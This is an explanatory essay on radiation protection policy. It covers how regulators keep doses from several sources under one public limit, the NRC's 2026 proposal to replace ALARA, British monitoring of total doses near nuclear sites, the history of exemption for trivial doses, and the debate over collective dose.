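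Optimisation also helps to keep a person's total dose under the limit, and may do more than the constraint does. Four plants that each gave a person 0.3 mSv, the most their constraint allowed, would together exceed the public limit, but if each had optimised down to 0.05 mSv, the total would be only 0.2 mSv. American data suggest that real doses are often that low. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) examined air emissions from 412 facilities, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that most gave doses of no more than 0.01 mSv a year and none gave more than 0.1 mSv. These figures don't show how much optimisation lowered the doses, because many of the facilities may have had little to release anyway.

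Optimisation's main weakness is that it is hard to enforce. An inspector can compare a dose with a limit, but must judge what is "reasonable". The ICRP advises regulators to examine an operator's procedures and judgements rather than insist on a specific outcome. It calls optimisation a "frame of mind", which inspectors cannot measure and operators cannot easily prove they have.

### The American proposal to drop ALARA

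American regulations call optimisation ALARA, short for "as low as is reasonably achievable". The NRC's proposed rule of July 2026 would replace both the term and the requirement with a "graded approach to dose management", in which specific duties apply at fixed dose levels. Employers must already train workers expected to receive more than 1 mSv a year and monitor those expected to receive more than 5 mSv. The NRC would add guidance on further measures as doses approach the limit.

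For doses to the public, planned guidance would give operators one acceptable way to comply. If the predicted dose were below 0.25 mSv a year, they would not need to analyse it further. At or above that level, they would compare the cost of reducing the dose with the benefit, which the NRC values at about $520 per millisievert avoided.

The main dose limits would stay at 50 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv a year for the public, but both would become more flexible. Operators could apply for higher public limits case by case. Workers could exceed certain annual limits under a planned extension if their doses stayed within multi-year limits.

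#### The arguments for and against

The NRC argues that ALARA no longer reflects what is reasonable. Companies differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and their own benchmarks are generally far higher than the NRC's value. The agency says companies have come to feel obliged to reduce doses by any available means, partly because they fear enforcement. Money then goes into removing tiny risks, and new nuclear technology becomes harder to build. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told Texas Public Radio that ALARA is a fair idea, but that in practice it forced companies to take increasingly stringent measures and created ambiguity because people disagree about what is reasonable.

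Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, compares ALARA to requiring motorists on a road with a 55 mph limit to also drive as slowly as is reasonably achievable. Drivers would not know whether that meant 50 or 25. The comparison captures the uncertainty well, but it does not explain why a radiation regulator cares about doses below the limit. Unlike the speeds of different cars, the doses a neighbour receives from different plants add up. A plant that gives its neighbours 0.9 mSv a year complies with the dose limit but leaves almost none of it for other sources.

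Opponents of removing ALARA expect doses to rise. Edwin Lyman, who leads the nuclear safety work of a watchdog group called the Union of Concerned Scientists, told Texas Public Radio that the removal would take away companies' incentive to maintain the practices that have protected workers and the public. The NRC accepts that ALARA has generally led to low doses. When it rejected the petitions against the linear model in 2021, it also defended ALARA against complaints about cost, explaining that a company complies by taking reasonable measures and does not have to reach the lowest possible dose. The agency says this description is still correct, and that the problem is how people have applied it.

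Existing plants would probably not change much. The NRC says that their current radiation protection programmes would comply with the new rule. Nieh told reporters that he did not expect major changes at large existing reactors (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). He expects the main benefit to go to companies designing smaller reactors, which could move faster with clearer requirements. The National Law Review says that the effect may depend on how far companies have built ALARA into licence conditions, contracts and their own procedures. The risk of higher doses is therefore greatest at new plants, where a designer's choice of shielding and filters may fix the dose for decades.

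The NRC has a good case for putting a clear price on dose. Its case for removing the duty to optimise is weaker, because it could have kept the duty and used the same price to define "reasonable". The agency considered clarifying ALARA but concluded that this would not solve the problem permanently. Its proposed guidance could also lead to choices that look poor at the NRC's own price for dose. In the example with 2,000 neighbours, the company could build design B without further analysis, because 0.2 mSv is below 0.25 mSv. But design C would cost only $100,000 more a year and avoid a dose that the NRC would value at $156,000 (own calculation).

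The savings the NRC could estimate are also modest. Its draft analysis puts them at about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry, from all the rule's changes combined. The agency says it could not quantify every benefit, and faster reactor development could be worth far more. But that larger benefit is a forecast, and the quantified savings do not establish it.

The NRC maintains that the graded approach is a form of optimisation and meets the country's international commitments. The cost comparison above 0.25 mSv resembles what the ICRP recommends, but the cut-off below that dose conflicts with the ICRP's view that nobody can decide in advance at what dose optimisation should stop. The NRC also says that optimisation has superseded ALARA, although the ICRP defines optimisation as keeping exposures as low as reasonably achievable.

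The two bodies disagree about the purpose of reducing doses below the limit. The NRC holds that the public is adequately protected at any dose under 1 mSv, and that going lower only provides a margin against exceeding the limit. The ICRP considers a lower dose worthwhile in itself because it means a lower risk. The linear model, which the NRC has kept, supports the ICRP's view that the risk continues to fall. The model does not determine whether the remaining risk is small enough to ignore, which is a separate judgement.

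#### The constraint on air emissions

The same proposal would loosen an American constraint on a single source. NRC rules now set a constraint of 0.1 mSv a year on the dose a member of the public may receive from a facility's radioactive air emissions. Power reactors have separate design objectives for their releases. The NRC wants to raise its emissions standards to 0.25 mSv, though operators could keep the old figure.

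The agency justifies the change by the size of the risk. Receiving 0.1 mSv every year for 70 years would raise a person's risk of fatal cancer by about 3.5 in 10,000, and receiving 0.25 mSv would raise it by about 9 in 10,000. Both figures are small compared with the 2,000 in 10,000 Americans who die of solid cancers anyway.

This comparison deals with one facility at a time. Ten facilities could each expose the same person to 0.1 mSv before the total reached the public limit, but only four could at 0.25 mSv each (own calculation). Few people live near four such facilities, and the change would make little difference to anyone's total if emissions stay as low as the EPA found them. But the EPA's findings also weaken the case for the change, because none of the 412 facilities needed a constraint above 0.1 mSv.

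The procedure for exceeding the new figure matters more than the figure. A facility whose emissions reached 0.25 mSv would have to report to the NRC every year and consider corrective action. If no action were worth its cost, the operator could propose a higher constraint, as long as it stayed below the public limit of 1 mSv. A new facility could do the same when it applied for a licence. This follows the ICRP's advice that a constraint should prompt a review and that regulators may fit the figure to the source. But one facility could then use up most of a nearby resident's limit because reducing its emissions was expensive. The cost test would not account for the share of that limit that other facilities might need later, unless the regulator added that consideration.

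Raising the figure also involves the EPA. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA can leave these emissions to the NRC only if it finds that the NRC's rules provide an "ample margin of safety". It made that finding for the current constraint. The NRC believes that 0.25 mSv would also qualify, but the EPA decides.

#### Status of the proposal

The rule was still a proposal in early October 2026, and news outlets had reported no final version. Senator Patty Murray had asked for a longer public comment period, but Nieh (2026) replied on 21 August that 45 days was enough. McDermott reported in July that the NRC expected to finish the rule in the coming months. Until it does, American operators must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), and the constraint on air emissions remains 0.1 mSv. The Department of Energy has already stopped using ALARA.

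## How regulators keep many sources under one limit

A constraint on each plant guarantees that a neighbour stays within the public limit only if few enough plants can reach that neighbour. If n sources each keep to a constraint c, the most anyone can receive from them is n × c, so a limit L is certain to hold only when

n × c ≤ L

A limit of 1 mSv leaves room for three sources at 0.3 mSv each, six at 0.15 mSv or ten at 0.1 mSv (own calculations). A regulator could guarantee that the total stays under the limit by refusing to license a fourth plant in a district where each may contribute 0.3 mSv, or by tightening every plant's constraint each time a new one opens. The ICRP relies instead on its presumption that one source will generally dominate a person's dose.

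### One source usually dominates

The ICRP states this presumption in paragraph 199 of Publication 103. In paragraph 174, it gives much the same claim as the reason regulators can treat sources one at a time.

The presumption can be quite inaccurate and still protect people. Suppose the largest source supplies a share s of someone's dose from regulated sources. If the dose from that source stays within its constraint c, the person's total can't exceed c ÷ s. With a constraint of 0.3 mSv, a source that supplies half the dose implies a total of at most 0.6 mSv. The total can pass 1 mSv only if the largest source supplies less than 30% of it (own calculations). With a looser constraint of 0.9 mSv, which the ICRP's lowest band would allow, the largest source would have to supply at least 90% of the dose to guarantee that the total stays within 1 mSv.

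Distance is one reason to expect a dominant source. Direct radiation from a building weakens with distance, so someone living at one plant's fence is usually too far from the next plant to receive much radiation from it. Distance separates sources less reliably when exposure comes through food and water, because a river or a stretch of sea may collect discharges from several plants, and one bed of mussels may contain material from all of them. The ICRP gives no measurements in either paragraph to support its presumption.

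### The most exposed person differs from source to source

A plant exposes different people to different doses, so regulators compare the constraint with the dose to a representative person. The ICRP previously used the term "critical group" and applied its restrictions to the average dose within that group. It introduced "representative person" in 2006, partly because "critical" unintentionally suggested a crisis. Cooper and colleagues, writing for the Health Protection Agency, then the British government's adviser on radiation, treat the two terms as equivalent.

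To find the representative person, an assessor has to work out how the plant's radiation reaches people. Someone may eat fish caught near the outlet, drink milk from cows that graze downwind, or spend hours on contaminated mud. The assessor adds up the dose from all these routes for each plausible set of habits. The dose also depends on age, because children and adults eat different amounts and their bodies handle radioactive material differently. Cooper and colleagues think it is usually enough to assess one-year-olds, ten-year-olds and adults. For certain radioactive forms of phosphorus, calcium and strontium, they also want assessors to check the fetus and the breastfed infant, who may receive a significantly higher dose than any of the other groups.

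Each plant has its own representative person, so adding the highest dose from each plant usually overstates the total dose any one person receives. The table gives invented yearly doses, in mSv, from three plants to three people.

| | Coastal plant | Plant among farms | Plant in town | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy eater of local fish | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Child on a dairy farm | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
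| Resident beside the town plant | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

Every plant uses its full constraint of 0.3 mSv, and the three highest doses add up to 0.90 mSv, but nobody receives more than 0.39 mSv. The district could add a fourth or fifth plant without anyone exceeding the limit, provided the new plants did not expose the same people. If all the plants discharged into the same fishing ground, the heavy fish eater would be the representative person for each of them and would receive the sum of their highest doses.

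The method can also understate someone's dose. The ICRP advises against basing the representative person on the extreme habits of one individual, so a person who eats far more shellfish than anyone else in the village may receive more than the assessed dose. The ICRP accepts this because one person's unusual diet would otherwise determine the design of a whole plant. The ceiling of n × c therefore applies to representative people, and someone with extreme habits could exceed it.

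### What counts as one source

The arithmetic also depends on what counts as one source. An operator with two reactors on one site might describe them as a single source with an allowance of 0.3 mSv, or as two sources with 0.6 mSv between them. The second description doubles the dose the operator may plan to give the neighbours, though it doesn't change the dose they actually receive.

The ICRP defines a source broadly, as any physical object or procedure that gives people a quantifiable radiation dose. A single source can be an X-ray machine, an entire hospital or power station, or a type of procedure such as nuclear medicine. When a plant releases radioactive material, the ICRP suggests treating the whole plant as the source. If the material has already spread through the environment, the source may be the part that reaches people.

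In paragraph 175, the ICRP warns against both dividing a source artificially to avoid having to protect people and lumping sources together to exaggerate the need for action. A regulator could, for example, treat every hospital in a region as one source and then demand expensive changes that no single hospital's dose would justify. The ICRP expects the regulator and operator to reach a practical agreement if both follow the spirit of its policy. That is little help when an operator has money at stake, because the ICRP gives no test for settling disputes.

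British law has a more definite test, quoted by Cooper and colleagues, which defines a single new source as "a facility or group of facilities, which can be optimised as an integral whole" for the disposal of radioactive waste. Two reactors that share a treatment plant would probably count as one source, since their managers can divide spending between waste streams to remove the most dose per pound. Splitting the reactors on paper would not change that. The test fits the purpose of a constraint, which is to restrict a designer's choices, but people could still disagree about which facilities a company could sensibly plan together.

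The same problem arises on a smaller scale when several sources expose the same worker. The ICRP advises designers who use a dose constraint to specify which sources it covers, so that these aren't confused with other sources affecting the same staff. It also says constraints should be low enough to keep workers within the dose limit. Large organisations with long experience often set their own constraints.

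In medical research, radiation doses to healthy volunteers are subject to a constraint but have no limit above it. A study may expose volunteers to radiation without benefiting them, and the ICRP recommends a constraint based on the study's benefit to society. Cooper and colleagues point out that a constraint can apply only to one source, which here means one study. Someone who volunteers for five studies could receive five times the dose while every research team complies. The public and occupational limits do not apply, because the ICRP treats this exposure as medical. Cooper and colleagues asked for further discussion of a yearly restriction across studies, which would be "neither a constraint nor a limit".

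### National rules compared

The ICRP usually leaves national regulators to set constraints for the public, though it recommends no more than about 0.3 mSv a year for waste disposal. The table compares British, European and American rules by the doses each adds together. The figures for the British site constraint, the European Union, Germany and the American fuel cycle, and the wording of the American public limit, are the commonly quoted versions and should be checked against the current legal texts before use.

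| Rule | Yearly figure | Doses that count towards it |
|---|---|---|
| British public limit | 1 mSv | All artificial sources, apart from medical care |
| British site constraint | 0.5 mSv | Discharges from one site |
| British source constraint | 0.3 mSv at most | One new source |
| British advice on new nuclear power stations and waste facilities | Less than 0.15 mSv | One new plant |
| EU public limit | 1 mSv | All authorised activities |
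| German discharge limits | 0.3 mSv for air and 0.3 mSv for water | Releases to air and to water, counted separately |
| American public limit | 1 mSv | One licensed operation |
| American fuel-cycle standard | 0.25 mSv | Plants that make or use uranium fuel, taken together |
| American air-emissions constraint | 0.1 mSv | One facility's releases to air |

Only the British and EU public limits cap a person's total. EU Directive 2013/59/Euratom applies the limit to the sum of a person's doses from all authorised activities, and requires the authorities to choose constraints consistent with that sum. In Britain, Cooper and colleagues go further by recommending that doses from past controlled releases be counted as well as those from present ones. They found the ICRP unclear on this point. They also advise against averaging the public limit over several years, except for people such as the young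 children of a patient treated with radioactive drugs.

The British site constraint limits how much a company can gain by splitting one site into several sources. If a company persuaded the regulator to treat three facilities on a site as separate sources, the source constraint would allow them 0.9 mSv in total, but the site constraint would cap the dose from their discharges at 0.5 mSv. Two neighbouring sites could still use the whole dose limit between them.

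The figure for new British plants is advice that the Health Protection Agency gave the government in 2009. Cooper and colleagues argue that designers can reduce doses more easily before a plant is built than afterwards, and that regulators should consider what other countries achieve. They also want a margin in case scientists revise their view of some health effects, such as diseases other than cancer, while a plant is being planned and built. Halving the constraint makes room for six sources under the 1 mSv limit instead of three, but they did not derive the figure by dividing the limit among an expected number of plants. The advice does not apply to existing plants. For contaminated land that someone wants to redevelop, the agency kept the maximum at 0.3 mSv.

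Germany's 0.3 mSv constraint is looser than it looks because it applies separately to air and water. A neighbour who breathes the air and eats fish from the river could therefore receive 0.6 mSv from one plant. The British constraint on a source covers all routes together.

American law applies the 1 mSv limit to each licensed operation, so two licensees could each give the same person 0.6 mSv and both comply, although the person would receive 1.2 mSv. That total would be unlawful under the EU rule. The American rule has a practical advantage, because an inspector who finds a dose above 1 mSv knows which company has broken the law. When two operators jointly exceed a limit on the total, someone must still decide which of them has to cut back. But a limit on each operation is in effect a very loose source constraint, since it allows a single operation to give a person the full 1 mSv.

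The fuel-cycle standard partly fills the gap. It caps a person's total dose from one industry, nuclear power stations and the factories that supply them, at 0.25 mSv, however many sites there are. It therefore protects someone who lives near several reactors more firmly than the British site constraint does. The standard does not cover hospitals or factories that use radioactive materials for other purposes, so a person's dose from those is additional. The constraint on air emissions, which the NRC proposes to loosen, covers only one facility and one route of exposure.

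A legal cap on the total dose also achieves little unless somebody adds up the doses. Regulators can rarely do this for an individual, but Britain makes a serious attempt every year.

### Measured totals near British sites

The Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste in England, publishes radioactivity monitoring results with other British agencies in a yearly report, Radioactivity in Food and the Environment (RIFE). The monitoring is independent of the nuclear industry and provides a check on the operators' own measurements. According to the Environment Agency's *Radioactivity in food and the environment* (2025), staff sample air, rainwater, drinking water sources, grass and seaweed, while partner organisations test foods such as milk.

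The Environment Agency's *RIFE 30 Technical Summary, Radioactivity in Food and the Environment, 2024* (2025) explains how the agencies turn about 10,000 analyses and dose-rate measurements into a total dose for one person. Surveyors first find out what people near a site eat and where they spend time. In 2024 they surveyed five places, including Sellafield, a large nuclear site on the Cumbrian coast. Assessors use the answers to build profiles of hypothetical people, such as someone who eats a lot of crab and lobster along with other seafood. For each profile, they calculate the dose from food, contaminated mud and sand, and direct radiation from the site, after subtracting natural background. They use models to fill gaps in the measurements. The profile with the highest dose becomes the representative person.

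The agencies first add up the doses from all the sources and then look for the person with the highest total, whereas an operator looks for the person who receives the highest dose from its own plant. The agencies' "total dose" is meant to include every artificial source in the environment. It excludes medical care and natural radiation, so it corresponds closely to the doses that count towards the public limit.

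The agencies assessed 25 places near nuclear sites for 2024. The table shows the three highest totals, with the highest in Scotland and in Wales.

| Place | Total dose in 2024 | Main contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Capenhurst | 0.22 mSv | Direct radiation from the site |
| Cumbrian coast near Sellafield | 0.20 mSv | Past discharges from a phosphate plant |
| Grove Centre, Amersham | 0.087 mSv | Direct radiation from the site |
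| Dounreay (Scotland) | 0.021 mSv | Food grown on nearby land |
| Trawsfynydd (Wales) | 0.010 mSv | Past discharges, through local food |

At 21 of the 25 places, the total dose was 0.021 mSv or less, about 2% of the limit. The highest doses from all 25 places add up to 0.78 mSv (own calculation), so even a person who received all of them would be within the limit.

Earlier years were similar, with the highest total at 24% of the limit in 2022 (Scottish Environment Protection Agency, *RIFE 28*) and 23% in 2023 (Environment Agency, *RIFE 29 Summary, Radioactivity in Food and the Environment, 2023*). An edition covering 2025 came out on 29 October 2026. The Environment Agency's web page for the series, *Radioactivity in food and the environment (RIFE) report* (2018), describes public exposure near the sites as low and within the limits.

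#### Overlapping sources in Cumbria

The Cumbrian coast is the best British test of the dominant-source presumption because several sources affect the same seafood. Sellafield and a nearby repository for low-level waste both discharge into the Irish Sea. A phosphate plant near Whitehaven also released slurry containing natural uranium and thorium until it closed in 1992. Those elements decay into others, including polonium-210, which gives a relatively high dose for the amount a person swallows.

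The agencies attribute 0.18 of the 0.20 mSv that the heavy crustacean eater received in 2024 to the phosphate plant, and only 0.018 mSv to Sellafield and the repository together. The ICRP argued that a well-chosen constraint on the dominant source would protect people, but regulators cannot apply a design constraint to this plant because it closed over thirty years ago. They can only allow for its dose when they decide how much other plants may release. If they had counted only the sites now in operation, they would have missed about nine-tenths of this person's dose.

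The figure for the phosphate plant is also uncertain. Polonium-210 occurs naturally in shellfish, so the agencies estimate the plant's share by subtracting the middle of the expected natural range from what they measure. In 2024 the levels in crustaceans were within or close to that range. The estimate of 0.18 mSv is too high if the natural level in the local lobsters was above the middle of the range, and too low if it was below. The agencies warn that small changes above background have a large effect on the calculated dose. The coast's total fell from 0.23 mSv in 2023 mostly because the lobsters contained less polonium, while the contribution from Sellafield and the repository hardly changed.

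Sellafield Ltd's *Environmental Performance Review 2025/26* (2026) puts the highest dose from the site's past and present activities at 0.044 mSv, more than twice the 0.018 mSv in the agencies' assessment. It explains that the agencies used data on all sources, and that most of the radioactivity came from elsewhere, while the company assessed only the site. Both figures can be right, because the agencies' representative person probably eats the seafood with the most polonium, and somebody with different habits receives more from Sellafield itself. A regulator should use 0.044 mSv to check Sellafield against a constraint, because that figure comes from an assessment of the site alone, and 0.20 mSv to check the limit.

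The same thing happens at Trawsfynydd, where the agencies' assessment of the site alone gives a dose of 0.037 mSv for one-year-olds, while the all-source method gives a total of 0.010 mSv. The total can be lower than one of its parts because the two methods may use different habits or assess different people. At doses this small, the difference doesn't affect whether anyone exceeds the limit, but it would matter a great deal if the total were 0.9 mSv.

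#### How far the evidence goes

At Capenhurst and Amersham, too, one contribution makes up most of the dose. These results support the ICRP less strongly than the Cumbrian result does, because the agencies look for the most exposed people close to each nuclear site, who are likely to receive most of their dose from that site. They would be less likely to find someone who lived some way from several sources and received a moderate dose from each. At present doses, though, such a person would be well within the limit.

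Sources abroad add little to people's doses. The agencies estimate that people in the Channel Islands receive less than 0.5% of the dose limit from the French reprocessing plant at La Hague and other local sources. British regulators can't set a constraint for La Hague, but its releases still count toward an islander's dose limit, and monitoring can at least measure how much they add.

Global figures support the same conclusion less directly. The United Nations' scientific committee on radiation now estimates that artificial sources in normal operation usually add only a few thousandths of a millisievert to a person's yearly dose, according to the Kyrgyz news site 24.kg's *Природный радиационный фон — главный источник облучения населения в мире*. The committee has also raised its estimate of the average natural dose from 2.4 to 3.0 mSv because data and methods have improved, not because radiation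 has increased. The British surveys are better evidence that the most exposed people stay within the limit, since a worldwide average can't show this.

These figures are weaker evidence that constraints keep doses low. The highest total dose in Britain in 2024, from all sources combined, was below the 0.3 mSv constraint for a single new source. Regulators there have not recently had to keep several plants under the limit while each used its full allowance. Other pressures have also pushed doses down. Under the OSPAR Convention, a treaty to protect the North-East Atlantic, Britain has promised to work towards close-to-zero concentrations of artificial radioactive material in the sea. That goal would require lower discharges even if everyone living near a plant received a dose far below the constraint. Near Sellafield, levels of most radioactive substances have fallen over the past three decades,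 although the decline has slowed.

The yearly surveys would also detect a breach only after it had happened. If four plants each gave the same fish eaters 0.3 mSv, surveyors could identify the excess and regulators could order reductions, but those people would already have received the dose.

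## Exempt sources and long-lived releases

Regulators set constraints only for the sources they control, and they exempt many weak sources from control because they judge the doses trivial. For example, a smoke detector may contain radioactive americium, but its owner needs no licence. Exempt doses do not count towards the public limit, so someone could receive many of them without anybody adding them up. The dose from a single plant can also rise over time if the plant releases long-lived material every year, because its neighbours receive a dose from what remains of earlier releases as well as from the latest one.

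### How small is trivial

Watches, smoke detectors and other weakly radioactive goods cross borders, so countries had reason to agree on what to exempt from regulation. The first international consensus was the IAEA's *Principles for the Exemption of Radiation Sources and Practices from Regulatory Control* (Safety Series No. 89, 1988). Experts worked on the text in Vienna in March 1988, and Cunningham, an NRC official, sent their draft to his colleagues in *International Guidance on the De Minimis Issue* (1988).

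The experts used both risk and natural background radiation to settle on a trivial dose of some tens of microsieverts a year (a microsievert is a thousandth of a millisievert). Most authors who had proposed a trivial level thought that nobody need worry about a yearly risk of death between one in ten million and one in a million. At the risk estimate of the time, 1% per sievert, that range corresponds to 10 to 100 microsieverts a year. The experts put natural background at about 2 millisieverts a year. People ignore its variation when they move house or go on holiday, so a dose of one to a few per cent of background, or 20 to 100 microsieverts a year, also seemed trivial.

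That figure was for one person's total dose, and one person may use several exempt products, so the experts suggested that each exempt source should give the most exposed people only about 10 microsieverts (0.01 mSv) a year. This repeats the two tiers of limit and constraint on a smaller scale. Three exempt sources at 10 microsieverts each would keep someone within the trivial range, and a hundred would reach the public limit of 1 mSv (own calculations). But while a regulator who licenses power stations knows how many there are, nobody keeps a list of the exempt products in a person's home.

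Soon afterwards, the estimated risk of radiation rose fivefold, to 5% per sievert. At that rate, 10 microsieverts carries a yearly risk of about 0.5 in a million, which is still within the range the experts considered negligible. A total of 30 microsieverts carries a risk of 1.5 in a million, slightly above that range (own calculations).

#### The test for a whole population

The experts also wanted a test for the combined effect on everyone. Collective dose is the sum of the doses to all the people a source exposes, measured in man-sieverts. A thousand people who receive 1 mSv each have a collective dose of 1 man-sievert, and so do a million people who receive 1 microsievert each. In Cunningham's draft, a regulator could exempt a practice, such as the sale of one kind of smoke detector, without a detailed study if each year of the practice led to a collective dose of no more than about 1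 man-sievert. By the linear model, a practice at that limit would cause about one death every 20 years (own calculation, at 5% per sievert).

The experts derived this figure from the cost of regulation. A formal study of how to reduce the doses would cost at least several thousand dollars. If the collective dose is small enough, the study costs more than the harm it could prevent, so a regulator can skip it. The experts claimed only that further work on such doses would not be worth the money, not that the doses were of no concern.

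Their argument depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a dose. The NRC now uses $520 per millisievert, which puts 1 man-sievert at $520,000. At that value, a regulator could skip a $20,000 study on these grounds only if the collective dose were below about 0.04 man-sievert (own calculation). The same reasoning would therefore give a much stricter test today, unless studies now cost far more.

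The draft does not allow a company to pass both tests by splitting a practice into pieces or diluting its waste. For consumer products, it treats the sale, use and disposal of one type of product across a whole country as a single practice. Waste was harder to define, and the experts recorded two proposals. If each landfill counts as a separate practice, an assessor can study the people who work or live there, but a country with 500 landfills could exempt 500 man-sieverts a year. Counting all the landfills together prevents this, but then no single group of people is clearly the most exposed.

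A product that passes the tests may still not qualify for exemption. Regulators have to consider accidents and misuse, and they may ban frivolous uses of radioactive material, however small the dose. Exemption remains part of the international system, and the IAEA's *Application of the Concept of Exemption* (2023) gives regulators newer guidance on granting it.

### The NRC's policy of 1990

In 1985 Congress told the NRC to develop a procedure for exempting waste whose radioactivity was "below regulatory concern". The agency went much further and tried to turn exemption into a general policy, which it published in the Federal Register (1990) on 3 July. The policy covered consumer products, contaminated land and buildings, recycled equipment, and very weakly radioactive waste that could go to places other than licensed disposal sites.

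The NRC would consider a practice for exemption if the most exposed group received an average of less than 0.1 mSv a year, ten times the figure in the international draft. For practices that spread material widely, such as consumer products, it chose a provisional limit of 0.01 mSv a year. The collective dose also had to be below 10 man-sieverts a year, not counting individual doses under 0.001 mSv a year. A practice that failed these tests could still be exempted after a fuller analysis.

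The agency defended the 0.1 mSv figure by arguing that people already accept such doses without thinking about them. Someone who moves from Washington to Denver receives an extra 0.6 to 0.7 mSv a year from natural sources, and a return flight across the country adds about 0.05 mSv.

The New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution, a campaign group, attacked this argument in *"Below Regulatory Concern" Hoax* (1990). It argued that few people know Denver has more natural radiation, so moving there is not evidence that people accept the risk. It also argued that someone who accepts one risk need not accept a second of the same size on top of it. The second objection is especially strong against a policy meant for many practices, because the NRC could compare each new practice with a move to Denver and reach the same answer, however many it had already exempted.

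The group was less careful in its claims about deaths, treating the NRC's estimate of about 4 fatal cancers per 10,000 people as certain. The estimate is an average for people who receive the full 0.1 mSv every year for 70 years, and the true number could be lower or higher.

#### Adding up the exemptions

The NRC's commissioners disagreed about how exemptions would add up. Chairman Kenneth Carr conceded that a handful of practices at 0.1 mSv each could bring one person's dose close to the public limit. He thought this highly improbable because the agency planned to watch for overlaps, but admitted that nobody knew how many exemptions people would request or what doses would result. For this reason, the NRC had adopted a lower figure of 0.01 mSv for widespread practices. It kept that figure provisional because it might prove needlessly strict if few exemptions followed.

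Commissioner James Curtiss, who supported the policy as a whole, wanted the lower figure to be permanent. He had the better case, because a regulator who raises the figure while exemptions are few can't easily reverse the decision. Once millions of homes contain an exempt product, nobody is likely to collect it.

Curtiss objected more strongly to the collective dose of 10 man-sieverts, which was ten times the figure in Safety Series No. 89 and about ten times the collective dose that the public received in 1986 from the releases of all American reactors. He calculated that if the NRC exempted fifteen practices at that level, it should expect 5 to 10 extra cases of serious harm a year. He thought this far too many for practices that the agency proposed to treat as beneath its concern.

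Carr's main reply was that each practice would cause less than one case a year, which didn't address Curtiss's concern about the sum over many practices. He also pointed out that the NRC had already exempted products with collective doses in this range: 8 man-sieverts a year from smoke detectors, 12 from watches with luminous dials and 86 from gas lantern mantles containing thorium. But the lantern mantles exceeded the new figure of 10 man-sieverts more than eightfold, so they are poor evidence that it was in line with past practice.

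#### Revocation

The 1990 policy lasted about two years. After a public outcry, the NRC began consensus talks in February 1991 and suspended the policy that July. According to the NRC (1993), the talks ended that December because it was hard to get all affected parties to take part. Congress then revoked the policy and its 1986 predecessor in the Energy Policy Act of 1992, and the agency formally withdrew them in August 1993.

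Some states had also wanted to set their own rules for the waste. Most commissioners wanted to stop states from sending exempt waste to licensed sites. Curtiss noted in the Federal Register that it was odd to call a risk too small to regulate yet insist on overruling a state that wished to regulate it.

Congress left the NRC's power to grant exemptions in place, and the agency went back to deciding individual requests under its older criteria. People could still receive doses from several exempt products, but the agency no longer had a common policy for judging them together.

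The NRC also lacked good records. According to a staff plan in the same file as the New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution's letter, companies had since 1983 reported their distribution of exempt products only every five years, without yearly figures. Staff found trends hard to follow and wanted annual reports again. The plan would also have tightened some old exemptions, which some of the policy's opponents might have welcomed. For example, the rule for smoke detectors still allowed 0.05 mSv a year, although manufacturers were generally meeting 0.01 mSv.

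The NRC's 2026 proposal to drop ALARA has reopened the question of when to stop reducing doses. Its cut-off for analysing public doses, 0.25 mSv a year, is two and a half times the figure in the abandoned policy. The comparison isn't exact, because operators below the cut-off would remain under licence and inspection, whereas exempt material leaves the regulatory system. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) suggests that the NRC could instead keep the duty to optimise and use guidance to tell companies when they have done enough.

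### The dispute over tiny doses

Curtiss's forecast multiplies very small doses by a very large number of people, which the ICRP now advises against. The ICRP introduced collective dose to compare ways of protecting people, chiefly workers, and states in paragraph 161 of Publication 103 that the quantity was not intended for such forecasts.

Comparisons are safer than forecasts because an error in the risk coefficient often affects both options equally. If radiation is only half as dangerous as the ICRP assumes, the design with the lower collective dose is still the better one. But this works only when the individual doses are of similar size. If one design gives 100 workers 1 mSv each and another gives a million members of the public 0.0001 mSv each, both have a collective dose of 0.1 man-sievert. They are equally harmful only if the risk per unit of dose is the same at both levels, which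 differ by a factor of 10,000.

In paragraph 162, the ICRP therefore asks assessors to state the range of doses and the period included in the total. If the doses vary widely, it asks them to divide the doses into bands in which the largest is no more than 100 or 1,000 times the smallest, and to report the number of people, average dose and uncertainty for each band. Readers can then see how much of the total comes from doses too small to study directly.

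#### Small numbers and uncertain biology

The ICRP adds that if the collective dose is small enough, assessors should note that the most likely number of extra cases is zero. At a risk of 5% per sievert, this applies below 20 man-sieverts (own calculation). Carr made a similar point in 1990, citing the view of the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation that collective dose gives a sensible estimate of deaths only at about 100 man-sieverts or more.

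This difficulty comes partly from small numbers, and it shrinks as practices accumulate. One practice at 10 man-sieverts a year has an expected toll of 0.5 deaths, so in most years it would cause none. Fifteen such practices have an expected toll of 7.5, and the chance of no deaths in a given year is less than one in a thousand. The three products on Carr's list together came to 106 man-sieverts, above the United Nations committee's threshold, although each was below it (own calculations). A regulator that applies the threshold to one practice at a time may never reach a total it considers worth estimating.

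Uncertainty about the biology does not shrink in the same way. If the linear model overstates the harm from a microsievert, it does so for every practice, so a sum over fifteen practices includes the error fifteen times. Whether radiation has a safe dose, as aspirin does, is disputed. People who compare collective dose to aspirin assume that it does when they argue that a hundred tablets may kill one person, but nobody dies if a hundred people take one each.

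Critics argue that leaving tiny doses out of the collective dose hides real deaths. The New England Coalition on Nuclear Pollution crudely accused the NRC of finding deaths acceptable as long as nobody knew who the victims would be. The critics' argument follows from the linear model, which the NRC itself used to set its figures. If an exempt product had given each of the roughly 250 million people in the United States in 1990 a dose of 0.0009 mSv a year, the collective dose would have been 225 man-sieverts a year, and the linear model would have predicted about 11 deaths a year. The NRC's cut-off would have reduced the official collective dose to zero (own calculation).

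Uncertainty alone does not justify that zero. The policy statement in the Federal Register quotes a US National Academy of Sciences committee's warning that the true risk at very low doses could be higher or lower than the straight line suggests. An assessor should therefore give a range that includes zero and extends above 11. The ICRP has good reason to object to a headline announcing 11 deaths, but a regulator who reports no effect claims just as much knowledge.

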